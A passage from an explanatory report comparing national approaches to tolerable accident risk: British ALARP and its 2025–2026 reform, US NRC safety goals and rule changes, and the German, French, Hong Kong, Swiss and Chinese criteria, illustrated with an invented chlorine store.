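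The factor is above one because the owner pays for the system while the neighbours bear the risk. It also leaves some margin for error in the accident frequencies, which could be several times too low. A fuller calculation would count avoided injuries, evacuation and damage as benefits. It would also discount deaths prevented in later years, which would reduce the benefit by about a sixth at the Treasury's health rate of 1.5 percent per year.

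The calculation also counts deaths in a single disaster the same as an equal number of separate deaths. Halving the risk of accident C alone, which kills 200 people, is worth £2,500 over 25 years. Halving the risk of accident A alone, which kills five, is worth the same because A happens forty times as often. Anyone who thinks losing 200 people in one night is worse than forty accidents with five deaths each has to add that judgement separately.

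### The complaint about a ratchet

In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce to speed up nuclear construction. John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator, led it, and its review, published that November, made 47 recommendations. Fingleton argued that regulators and operators had come to stress "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", so that ALARP sometimes worked as a ratchet.

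The clearest example is the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give its neighbours in normal operation. ONR divided the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million per year by an estimated 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, on the standard assumption that risk stays proportional to dose however small the dose. The result was 0.02 millisieverts per year, which ONR made its Basic Safety Objective. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from nature and medicine, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08, four times the annual objective. Fingleton also found that ONR had lowered some dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

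Relevant good practice can tighten in the same way. When one plant adopts an expensive feature, inspectors may cite it as a precedent when they assess the next. The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor was a proven design, but when it was proposed for Britain, some inspectors objected to its spent fuel pool being on an upper floor. They cited a rule at Sizewell B that limited lifting heights to 30 centimetres, although that reactor had a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have required a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable cost and delay.

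The designers of the same reactor also added expensive filters to its ventilation. Fingleton reports that the filters cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 millisievert per year, each person's risk of death fell by about 5 in a billion per year. If 1,000 neighbours received the full reduction for 60 years, the filters would have prevented 0.0003 deaths, a benefit worth £600, or £6,000 with a factor of ten.

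So for emissions in normal operation, even the strictest version of the cost test would not have required the filters. More likely, nobody applied the test. Fingleton makes the same point in discussing cost-benefit analysis, which operators rarely use. Most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative, and many would rather pay for an extra safeguard than argue with an inspector. Operators who do argue can win, as the Atomic Weapons Establishment did when it saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection.

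Fingleton nevertheless recommended changing the test as well, to one of proportionality, which would take account of the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk, the cost, and whether the measure might stop a desirable activity. Some judges have asked whether a precaution is disproportionate to the risk, and others whether it is grossly so. In the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum*, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, but lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The law firm Burges Salmon reads Fingleton's recommendation as an attempt to put Lord Mance's view into legislation. With a factor of one, the owner of the chlorine store would have to be willing to spend £7,500, instead of £75,000 with a factor of ten or £15,000 with a factor of two.

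Fingleton's other main recommendation was that ministers, rather than regulators, should define what is tolerable. A single large reactor that replaces gas can avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, along with the harm that burning gas does to people's health. An inspector judging a valve can't count those benefits, but a government setting the boundaries can. This fits HSE's original idea that people tolerate a risk for its benefits. But the whole country gets the benefits while the neighbours bear the risk, which is the problem the Dutch ceiling is meant to prevent.

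### The reform of 2026

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) accepted that the nuclear industry's use of the framework had become too cautious. It promised an expert panel, due to report by June 2026, to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for the industry. It did not change the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. On the cost test, it did less than Fingleton had wanted. It kept gross disproportion but undertook to define the term in law, with a consultation by the summer and any changes final by the end of the year. A definition would clear up a mistake in the document, which describes the test as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost, rather than the cost to the benefit.

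ONR consulted on its revised principles from July to 18 September. ONR (2026) explained that it had dropped the word "objective" to make clear that the lower numbers mark the point where inspectors stop asking for improvements, and are not targets for operators. It also raised several of these lower numbers. The yearly dose level for a person off the site rose from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, and the level for site employees who do not work with radiation rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

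By ONR's earlier method, 0.1 millisieverts is a risk of 5 in a million per year, the same as at the house next to the chlorine store and five times the broadly acceptable level. ONR cited the doses that sites could give their neighbours and how accurately those doses can be measured. It did not argue that people had become more willing to tolerate risk. It also raised the off-site dose levels for faults that a plant is designed to withstand, from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts, but left the levels for the risk of death and the frequency of accidents unchanged. The draft therefore applies a stricter standard to the risk of death from accidents than to the risk from routine emissions.

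Defenders of the old practice had already answered part of the complaint by telling the taskforce that the objectives had never bound anyone and were only a guide to when inspectors should stop. Fingleton replied that ONR had described them as reflecting modern standards and expectations, so operators and inspectors treated them as targets. The new name suits both sides because it describes the rule as the defenders had always understood it and drops the wording that Fingleton blamed for the misunderstanding.

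The defenders could also point to the system's record, since the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report found independent regulation generally effective in securing safety and, in some areas, world-leading. A taskforce member told MPs in April 2026, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the taskforce had identified a problem with the whole system and had not simply blamed regulators for being averse to risk. If the fault lies mostly in how companies and inspectors behave, changing the legal test may do little to fix it and will weaken protection for neighbours where the test already works.

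In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the case for the reform. They argue that it rests on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there is any trade-off. They also say the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Such a comparison matters for tolerability because carbon savings are a reason to accept more risk from a reactor only if a safer source could not deliver them too.

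The panel missed its deadline, and ONR was still waiting for its findings on 27 July. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. By then, according to *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026), both Starmer and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor who had demanded a change of culture from the industry, had left their posts. ONR planned to publish its final principles by the end of 2026 and to update the risk framework once it had the panel's findings.

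## The United States: goals set against everyday risks

British nuclear regulators stopped calling their lower risk numbers "objectives" in 2026, because operators had treated them as targets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, has numerical goals for the risk of death near a reactor, but it does not use them to decide whether a plant may operate.

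The argument for this is that a reactor's neighbours already run risks from cars, falls, fires and illness, and if the reactor adds a thousandth to those risks, they have no reason to worry about living where they do. A goal also lets the regulator ask whether its rules are strict enough without every licence hearing becoming a dispute over a calculated probability.

### From Three Mile Island to the 1986 policy

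The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left regulators to work out what that meant. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes how for two decades they relied on pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and several layers of protection, known as defence in depth, without calculating risk. A method for calculating the risk of a water-cooled reactor became available only in 1975, with the government's Reactor Safety Study.

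In March 1979 part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The president's commission on the accident told NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. In October 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, NRC's expert review panel, proposed a first set of trial numbers. Each was a pair, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal. The committee also wanted owners to keep reducing risk as long as this cost no more than $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death. It gave slightly more weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The proposal resembled the scheme Britain published eight years later.

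NRC did not adopt the pairs. Its 1983 policy, issued for a two-year trial, set single figures for the risk of death near a plant. The trial policy also stated that a large core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation, and that a safety improvement was worth $1,000 for every person-rem it averted. A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, equal to one person receiving one rem, or 10 millisieverts. By the industry's conversion at the time, $1,000 per person-rem came to about $10 million per life saved.

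During the trial, staff could not use the goals in licensing, and nobody could litigate them in NRC hearings. The staff compared several past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how they treated uncertainty and factors outside the goals. The final policy of August 1986 left out the core-melt figure and the price per person-rem. The advisory committee had warned that cost-benefit analysis might become the main factor in safety decisions.

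### A thousandth of existing risks

The policy sets two qualitative goals. Individuals should be protected so that they "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The risks of nuclear power to society should be comparable to or less than those of other viable ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two numerical objectives show whether plants achieve these goals:

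- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

In 1980 accidents killed about 106,000 of the country's 227 million people, or 4.7 in 10,000, and cancer killed about 416,000, or 1.8 in 1,000. Rounding these to 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000 gives

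5 in 10,000 × 0.001 = 5 in ten million per year for prompt death

2 in 1,000 × 0.001 = 2 in a million per year for cancer death

If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant that exactly meets the cancer objective, the plant causes one cancer death among them every five years. Other causes of cancer kill about 200 of them every year.

The NRC's commissioners considered 0.1 percent low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern. They added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant, so the percentage is a judgement, like the 1 percent of children's death rate behind the Dutch limit. The two methods give similar results, since the American figure of 5 in ten million is half the Dutch one. But the Dutch limit applies even at the most exposed house, while the American figure is an average over everyone within a mile, some of whom may run a much higher risk.

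A goal set as a share of everyday risk also rises and falls with that risk. In 2022 accidents killed about 227,000 Americans, or 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. The 0.1 percent rule, applied to that year's rate, would allow a reactor a risk of nearly 7 in ten million, but a rise in overdoses is a poor reason to accept a more dangerous reactor. The NRC's guidance avoids this problem by keeping the older figure of 5 in ten million.

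The cancer objective is meant to represent the risk to society, but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that it actually measures individual risk. A reactor near a city and one in a desert can meet it equally well. The 1983 version averaged the risk over 50 miles. Reducing this to ten miles made the objective stricter, because a wider circle includes many people who would receive little radiation.

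Neither objective covers contaminated land. In 2000, the staff considered adding a goal for it but decided that the available methods could not predict contamination well enough. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the advisory committee wanted NRC to explore a policy on the economic damage from accidents. The commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

### Stand-ins for the risk of death

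To compare a plant with the health objectives, an analyst must estimate how often accidents damage the core, how often radioactive material then escapes the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor), where the wind carries it, who lives there and how fast they leave. Each step adds uncertainty, and the plant's owner has little control over the later ones. The NRC therefore uses two substitute measures that depend only on the plant. Its benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release, meaning an escape large and early enough to kill neighbours before they can evacuate.

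Simple multiplication connects these benchmarks with the health objectives. If large early releases happen once in 100,000 years, the plant meets the objective for prompt death as long as each release gives the average person within a mile at most a 5 percent chance of dying:

1 in 100,000 × 0.05 = 5 in ten million

Core damage once in 10,000 years likewise meets the cancer objective if each accident gives the average person within ten miles at most a 2 percent chance of fatal cancer. NRC staff used existing risk assessments to choose the release figure, so that it would meet the objective for prompt death without being needlessly strict. The two benchmarks also balance prevention and containment, because a plant that damages its core once in 10,000 years meets both only if at most one such accident in ten leads to a large early release.

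NRC's first attempt at a stand-in for releases failed. The 1986 policy suggested that any "large release" should be rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year, and the staff spent years trying to define "large". By 1993 they had given up, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. William Travers, NRC's senior staff official, raised a similar concern about core damage in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000). He advised against making the figure of 1 in 10,000 a fundamental goal, because for most plants it could be stricter than the health objectives and would in effect set a new standard.

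The stand-ins affect plants mainly when an owner proposes a change, such as testing a pump less often. If the plant's core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000, or its frequency of large early releases is above 1 in 100,000, NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it the same.

The benchmarks make it harder for NRC to impose new requirements on existing plants. Under the "backfit rule", a requirement that goes beyond adequate protection must substantially increase safety, and the increase must justify the cost. NRC staff count a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 as clearly substantial. A plant with a total core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 cannot achieve a cut that large, so the case for a smaller improvement there needs further argument.

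The goals therefore both guide and limit what the regulator can demand. By 1990 reactor designers had set themselves a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 for new plants, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. The commissioners applauded the target but said they would not base new requirements on it. In Britain, designers who set a stricter target might have raised the standard for everyone, because an expensive feature at one plant can become relevant good practice for the next.

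### Goals, not limits

In 1998 the advisory committee returned to the idea of an upper limit above each goal. NRC would act at once if a plant's risk was above the limit, weigh costs and benefits if it was between the limit and the goal, and do nothing if it was below the goal. Travers replied that the backfit rule already worked in much this way. NRC must order any change that adequate protection requires, and it may order other changes only if they bring a substantial and cost-justified gain in safety. Unlike the committee's proposal and the British bands, however, the rule has no number marking the point where adequate protection ends.

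Adequate protection is a judgement about a particular plant and site, covering the plant's design, construction, maintenance and operation. NRC presumes that a plant which complies with its regulations provides adequate protection, but it can order further measures if a new hazard comes to light. The goals apply to the regulations themselves. The advisory committee said in 1989 that the regulations should be tested by whether the plants licensed under them, taken as a class, meet the goals.

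At an NRC workshop in November 1999, neither industry representatives nor Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the policy rewritten. The industry representatives thought the 1986 text had worked well and feared that promoting the stand-ins would create a much stricter standard. Public Citizen feared that NRC would use new goals to relax its rules, and doubted the calculations. In June 2000 the commissioners approved most of the staff's changes and told them to state in the text that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) includes the draft, which explains that the numbers should serve as aiming points and could not replace the regulations, because the methods had large uncertainties and the data had gaps. The commissioners then decided not to issue the revised statement, and the 1986 text still stands.

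The weakness of this position is that someone living near a plant can't enforce a goal the way a Dutch resident can enforce the legal limit. Defenders answer that inspectors can check whether a pump works or a containment is leak-tight, but nobody can observe a frequency of 1 in 100,000. They can add that the sample of plants the NRC reviewed in 1990 did better than the health objectives required, but that result came from the same kind of calculation that the commissioners considered too uncertain to use as a licensing standard.

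### No single American tradition

The NRC's approach covers only reactors. The United States has no federal numerical criterion for the risk of accidents at chemical plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the owner of a large chlorine store to work out how far the gas would travel if the biggest tank emptied in ten minutes in calm, stable weather, but the owner does not have to estimate how often that would happen. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires operators to analyse their hazards but sets no tolerable frequency. No federal decision would therefore depend on the risk of 5 in a million per year at the house nearest the chlorine store, and the owner might never calculate it.

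EPA does use numerical risk criteria for toxic substances that factories release into the air in normal operation. Under a policy it adopted in 1989 for benzene, it generally treats a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as acceptable. It then decides what further cuts are needed to provide an "ample margin of safety", taking cost into account and aiming to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. Congress kept this approach when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990.

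These figures are risks over a lifetime, while the Dutch ones are risks per year. Spread over 70 years, 1 in 10,000 is about 1.4 in a million per year, and 1 in a million is about 1.4 in 100 million per year, close to the Dutch government's original maximum and negligible levels. However, the American range applies to a different hazard, and its upper end is a presumption that EPA can depart from.

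For workers, the main risk threshold comes from a lawsuit. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so exposure should be as low as feasible. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, in the leading opinion, held that the law required a safe workplace rather than a risk-free one, so OSHA first had to show that the existing risk was significant. For example, he suggested that a reasonable person would not consider a 1 in a billion chance of dying significant but might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance so. OSHA has used 1 in 1,000 over a working life as its guide ever since. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with an estimate of the risk.

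| Hazard | Number as stated | Per year | Role of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, prompt death within a mile | 0.1% of other accident risk | 5 in ten million | Goal for the regulations |
| Reactor, cancer death within ten miles | 0.1% of other cancer risk | 2 in a million | Goal for the regulations |
| Toxic air emissions, most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 1.4 in a million | Presumed upper end of acceptable risk |
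| Toxic air emissions, wider population | 1 in a million over a lifetime | 1.4 in 100 million | Aim for as many people as possible |
| Toxic substances at work | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years | 22 in a million | Clearly significant risk, which justifies regulation |
| Accidents at chemical plants | None | None | None |

Numerical risk levels limit both OSHA and the NRC, but at different stages. OSHA must show a significant risk before it can regulate a workplace hazard, while the NRC's goals for reactors suggest when it has regulated enough.

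### A reactor rule that lets applicants propose the number

Core damage frequency suits reactors with solid fuel and water cooling. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is already liquid, so core damage is hard to define. In 2019 Congress told NRC to write licensing rules that could apply to any type of reactor. Those rules, Part 53 of NRC's regulations, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Developers can choose Part 53 instead of the older licensing routes.

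Part 53 makes total risk to the public part of the licensing requirements. *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) requires an analysis of public risk that includes "comprehensive risk metrics" and meets a performance objective for them. The rule does not specify the metrics or the objective. Each applicant proposes its own, and NRC decides whether they provide an appropriate level of safety. The 1986 health objectives are one acceptable choice, but NRC (2026) stressed in its replies to public comments that the rule does not require them.

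Some fixed numbers remain. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that, in the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, nobody at the edge of the exclusion area around it may receive more than 25 rem in any two hours. NRC's *Part 53* notes another change, which allows a reactor inside a town of more than about 25,000 people if an assessment compares the risk to society with the benefits. The 1986 objectives help little with that comparison because they don't take into account how many people an accident could harm.

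People who disagree about nuclear power criticised the missing number for similar reasons. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, told NRC that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, complains in *Part 53* that the rule doesn't clearly define "safe enough", which leaves applicants uncertain. Another objection was that NRC's own metrics took years of research and debate, so no company could develop a new one and get it approved within a single application, and applicants would fall back on the 1986 objectives.

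One commenter wanted the rule to follow the levels of risk that Congress had endorsed in the Clean Air Act. NRC replied that the act does not change its authority to set safety standards. More generally, it said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough, and that it had left the choice open so that the rule could fit very different designs. In August 2026 it published a draft guide to acceptable metrics (*Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026), with comments due by 21 September. If most applicants choose the 1986 objectives, numbers that began as goals for the regulator will become the working standard for new reactors, although no law will require them.

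### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

NRC's radiation rules have also required licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty similar to Britain's ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a broad reform of NRC. It directed the agency to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose. The order also called for NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

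The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026, and comments closed on 31 August. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would be the most significant revision of the radiation rules since 1991. The proposal would remove ALARA but keep the existing dose limits, and it would keep the linear model but narrow its use.

Ho Nieh, NRC's chairman, defended the change as a way to make regulation more predictable. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) quotes him as saying that designers of new reactors "are trying to hit a moving target", because people disagree about how much shielding is reasonable. NRC concluded that a separate ALARA duty can add cost and complexity without measurably improving safety. Nieh expected little change at existing plants and hospitals, which have had ALARA procedures for years. His complaint resembles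 Fingleton's about British regulators, but NRC's remedy goes further, since the British government kept the duty to reduce risk.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that NRC has undercut its own case by confirming the science behind the linear model. If every dose carries some risk, a dose below the limit is still worth reducing when that is cheap. This is a strong objection to dropping the principle altogether, but a weaker one to Nieh's narrower point that a designer needs to know when to stop. NRC could address that point while keeping the principle, by setting a dose below which it would require no further reduction.

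The limits alone allow more risk than the 1986 goals. The general limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert per year, the same as the international limit. That dose carries a risk of 5 in 100,000 per year, 25 times the cancer objective. A separate EPA standard holds nuclear power plants to a quarter of that dose, which still carries about six times the objective's risk. NRC's ALARA design guide for reactors is much lower, at 5 millirem (0.05 millisieverts) per year, a risk of 2.5 in a million. The 2001 draft policy listed this guide among the rules that keep routine emissions so low that NRC does not need to check them against the goals at each plant. If the guide lost its force along with ALARA, a new plant could comply with every dose limit and still exceed the cancer objective in normal operation.

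## Germany, France, Switzerland and China: other ways to judge industrial risk

German planners, like the EPA in the United States, look at how far the effects of an accident at a chemical site would reach but do not estimate how often one would happen. France estimates frequencies, but only in broad classes. Hong Kong and Switzerland divide the FN graph into bands. China sets numerical limits that depend on who the plant's neighbours are.

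### Germany: distances without frequencies

German planning law has kept industrial and residential areas apart since the 1950s, and since the late 1970s authorities have recommended minimum distances to protect residents from fumes and noise. In 2005 two expert commissions added distances to protect them from major accidents. *Implementing Art.12 of the Seveso II Directive* (Basta, Struckl and Christou, 2008), a European Commission report on planning around hazardous sites, describes how these distances work.

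The planner starts from a reference accident, such as a leak of a defined size, and calculates the distance at which its effects fall to a fixed value. The value is 1.6 kilowatts per square metre for heat, 0.1 bar for blast and the ERPG-2 for toxic gas. The ERPG-2 is the highest concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting harm. Beyond the calculated distance, authorities can generally assume that the accident would not seriously endanger anyone.

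The ERPG-2 for chlorine is 3 parts per million, or about 9 milligrams per cubic metre. In the invented chlorine store, the pipe leak (accident A) produces about 440 milligrams per cubic metre at the nearest house, about fifty times as much. A town that took this leak as its reference accident would therefore not zone the land there for new homes, whether the pipe leaked once in 5,000 years or once in 50,000.

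Germany leaves out frequencies mainly for legal reasons. An operator may run a hazardous plant only if it can show that dangerous effects from an accident can reasonably be excluded, which authorities judge by technical rules and expert opinion. The plant must also follow the state of the art in safety technology, which becomes stricter as technology improves. On this reasoning, a plant that does so already poses negligible risk outside the site.

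The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 1978, in a case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. It held that the law cannot demand absolute certainty that a technology will do no harm, and that citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of practical reason. The court put no number on those limits.

In 2011 the Dutch ministry conceded that the evidence behind standard failure frequencies was weak, which gives engineers another reason for caution. A distance calculated from a defined leak also depends on models, but not on those frequencies.

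The weak point of the German method is the choice of reference accident. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, German assessments leave out anything larger, such as the collapse of a tank, the delayed ignition of an explosive cloud, or a fire that makes several containers fail together. Accident C, which kills 200 people in the invented town, would therefore have no effect on where the town may build. The agency argues that planning only for representative accidents amounts to denying that larger ones can happen. Whoever chooses the reference accident still judges the larger one too unlikely to plan for, but gives no probability that others could challenge.

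The distances also don't limit how many people a town may put just beyond them. They don't help much where homes already stand too close, and the 2005 guide does not apply to those cases. Authorities deal with them one by one, and Basta and colleagues list existing situations among the exceptions in which Germany allows other tools, including probabilities.

Even the fixed values involve judgement. The German value for heat is about half the French and Italian values, but the German value for blast is twice the French and more than three times the Italian. The Danish agency explains the German blast value as an average of the pressure that damages hearing and the much lower pressure that breaks windows.

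### France: a grid of classes

In September 2001 a fertiliser plant in Toulouse exploded and killed about 30 people. A July 2003 law, which drew on that disaster and on floods in the south in 2002, changed how France controls building around its most dangerous sites. Rules issued in 2005 also require operators to give a probability for each potential major accident in their safety reports.

*Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* (Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine, 2011) describes the method. The operator lists every major accident that could happen at the site and puts each into one of five probability classes, from E, the rarest, to A. It then assigns a severity class by counting the people within reach, without having to predict how many would die. It makes a separate count for the area where the accident would kill at least 5 percent of those exposed, the area where it would kill at least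 1 percent, and the area where it would cause irreversible injury. The worst of the three counts decides the severity class.

The two classes place the accident in a grid. The table below shows only the count for the 1 percent area.

| Severity (people in the 1% area) | E: below 10⁻⁵ per year | D: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | C: 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | B: 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | A: above 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous (more than 100) | Conditional | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
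| Catastrophic (10 to 100) | Reduce | Reduce | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Significant (1 to 10) | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | Refuse | Refuse |
| Serious (1) | Accept | Accept | Reduce | Reduce | Refuse |
| Moderate (none) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reduce |

If any accident is in a "refuse" box, the prefect, the state's local representative, denies a new plant its permit and can withdraw an existing plant's permit. In a "reduce" box, the operator must prove that it has taken every safety measure available at an acceptable cost, much as in the middle British band.

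The French method draws circles around a plant and ignores wind direction. The frequencies used earlier counted only accidents that happened when the wind blew towards the town, so we multiply them by ten to place the chlorine store in the grid.

| Accident | Frequency per year | Probability class | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pipe leak | 2 in 10,000 | C | Catastrophic or worse | Refuse |
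| B, larger leak | 5 in 100,000 | D | Disastrous | Refuse |
| C, tank rupture | 5 in a million | E | Disastrous | Conditional |

The severity of accident A is determined by its death toll. If nobody's chance of dying is above 10 percent, at least 50 people must be in the cloud for five deaths to be expected.

The owner could respond by fitting an automatic shut-off valve. INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, moves an accident one class down if a barrier fails in no more than one case in ten. With such a valve, accident A would drop to class D and accident B to class E. If accident A is catastrophic rather than disastrous, an existing store could then keep its permit. A new store could not get a permit, because a new plant may have a disastrous accident in class E only if the accident would stay in that class with a safety barrier removed, and accident B would return to class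 D without the valve.

The French system has an advantage over the Dutch one because it gives a company credit for extra protection such as the valve, which the standard Dutch failure rates ignore. French operators choose their own method and have to justify it to the authorities. This rewards investment in safety but makes it harder to compare two sites.

Broad frequency classes suit the evidence, since engineers can seldom estimate closely how often a tank will rupture. But small differences near a class boundary can change the decision. A disastrous accident at 1.1 in 100,000 per year is in a "refuse" box, while one at 0.9 in 100,000 may be allowed. Each accident is also assessed separately, so a plant with many unlikely accidents could pass where a plant with a single likelier one fails. A cap limits this problem by normally allowing no more than five accidents in the "reduce" boxes closest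 to refusal.

A separate procedure covers the buildings nearby. For each spot on the map, the authorities find the worst effect that any accident could have there and add up the probability classes of the accidents that could cause it. Three class E accidents that could each kill at least 5 percent of the people at a spot give it a hazard level of "high plus", and six make it "very high". There are seven levels, and each has consequences for owners and builders:

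- At the highest level, the state expropriates homes. At the next two, homeowners gain the right to make the local authority buy them out.
- New homes are banned at the top four levels. At the lower ones, builders may have to fit protection such as blast-resistant windows.

The company, the state and local government share the cost of buying property. They can pay to make the plant safer instead if that would cost less than buying the houses. When French and Dutch experts assessed the same invented fuel depot, an isolated house was a problem under both systems, but it would have been expropriated only under the French rules.

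### Hong Kong and Switzerland: bands on the graph

Hong Kong has little room for separation distances. Its government caps the individual risk to people outside a hazardous site at 1 in 100,000 per year, and it judges societal risk with two lines on the FN graph:

upper line: F(N) = 0.001 / N

lower line: F(N) = 0.00001 / N

The lines mark out three bands like the British ones, with unacceptable risks above the upper line, acceptable risks below the lower line, and ALARP in between. Both lines have a slope of −1, so for any number of deaths the frequency on the upper line is 100 times that on the lower line.

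| Deaths | Unacceptable above, per year | Acceptable below, per year | Chlorine store, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100 in a million | 1 in a million | 5.5 in a million |
| 100 or more | 10 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| 200 or more | 5 in a million | 0.05 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

The store is in the middle band throughout, and the risk at the nearest house is half the individual limit. Hong Kong could license the store once its owner had taken all reasonable measures to reduce the risk, although that risk is twenty times the Dutch guide for 200 deaths.

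Unusually, the upper line on the Hong Kong graph drops vertically at 1,000 deaths, from 1 in a million per year to 1 in a billion. An accident that could kill more than 1,000 people is therefore unacceptable if its likelihood is above 1 in a billion per year, and the owner cannot justify it by showing that further precautions would cost too much.

Switzerland also uses two lines for chemical sites, but with a slope of −2. It has a similar pair of numbers for reactors. According to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey of nuclear regulators, Swiss law limits core damage at existing plants to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and sets an objective of 1 in 100,000. The objective for large early releases is 1 in a million.

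A band keeps the decision from depending on one uncertain figure. If the true frequency is three times the estimate, a site in the middle of a hundredfold band usually stays within it, while a site just below a single limit would be illegal. But somebody still has to decide which safety measures are reasonable for each site in the band.

### China: limits that depend on the neighbours

China has numerical limits for individual and societal risk. The State Administration of Work Safety set the first national limits in its *Interim Provisions on the Supervision and Management of Major Hazardous Sources of Dangerous Chemicals* (2011). These required the most dangerous chemical sites to calculate their risks, and limited individual risk to 3 in ten million per year at schools, hospitals and government offices, and 1 in a million per year at dense housing, shops and workplaces.

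The rules on paper did not prevent the worst accident of the following years. In August 2015 a warehouse in the port of Tianjin caught fire and exploded, killing 173 people. Swords and Liang (2020), in *How China is establishing a new COMAH system*, write that regulations for permits and planning existed there, but that people simply did not follow them. The operator stored more hazardous goods than its permit allowed, and other buildings stood closer than the planning rules permitted. (COMAH, in the title, is the British term for the control of major accident hazards.)

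China's current standard, GB 36894-2018, took effect in March 2019. Its technical contents are compulsory, according to the English version of *Risk criteria for hazardous chemicals production unit and storage installations* (2018), issued by SAMR, China's market regulator. Like Dutch law, the standard limits location-based individual risk. The limits depend on what is near the plant and how old the plant is.

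| Neighbour | New, rebuilt or expanded plant, per year | Existing plant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schools, hospitals, care homes, museums, prisons; housing with 30 or more households | 0.3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Housing with 10 to 29 households | 3 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Housing with fewer than 10 households | 10 in a million | 30 in a million |

Offices, shops, hotels and stadiums fall into the same three rows according to size. The standard treats schools and hospitals as highly sensitive because the people there are less able to protect themselves, and museums as important because they are hard to evacuate.

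The Chinese limit for a new plant beside a town is about three times stricter than the Dutch one. The chlorine store's risk of 5 in a million would be about 17 times the Chinese limit. If the store already existed, the owner would have to cut the risk by two-fifths. A new store with the same risk would be legal next to a hamlet of nine households.

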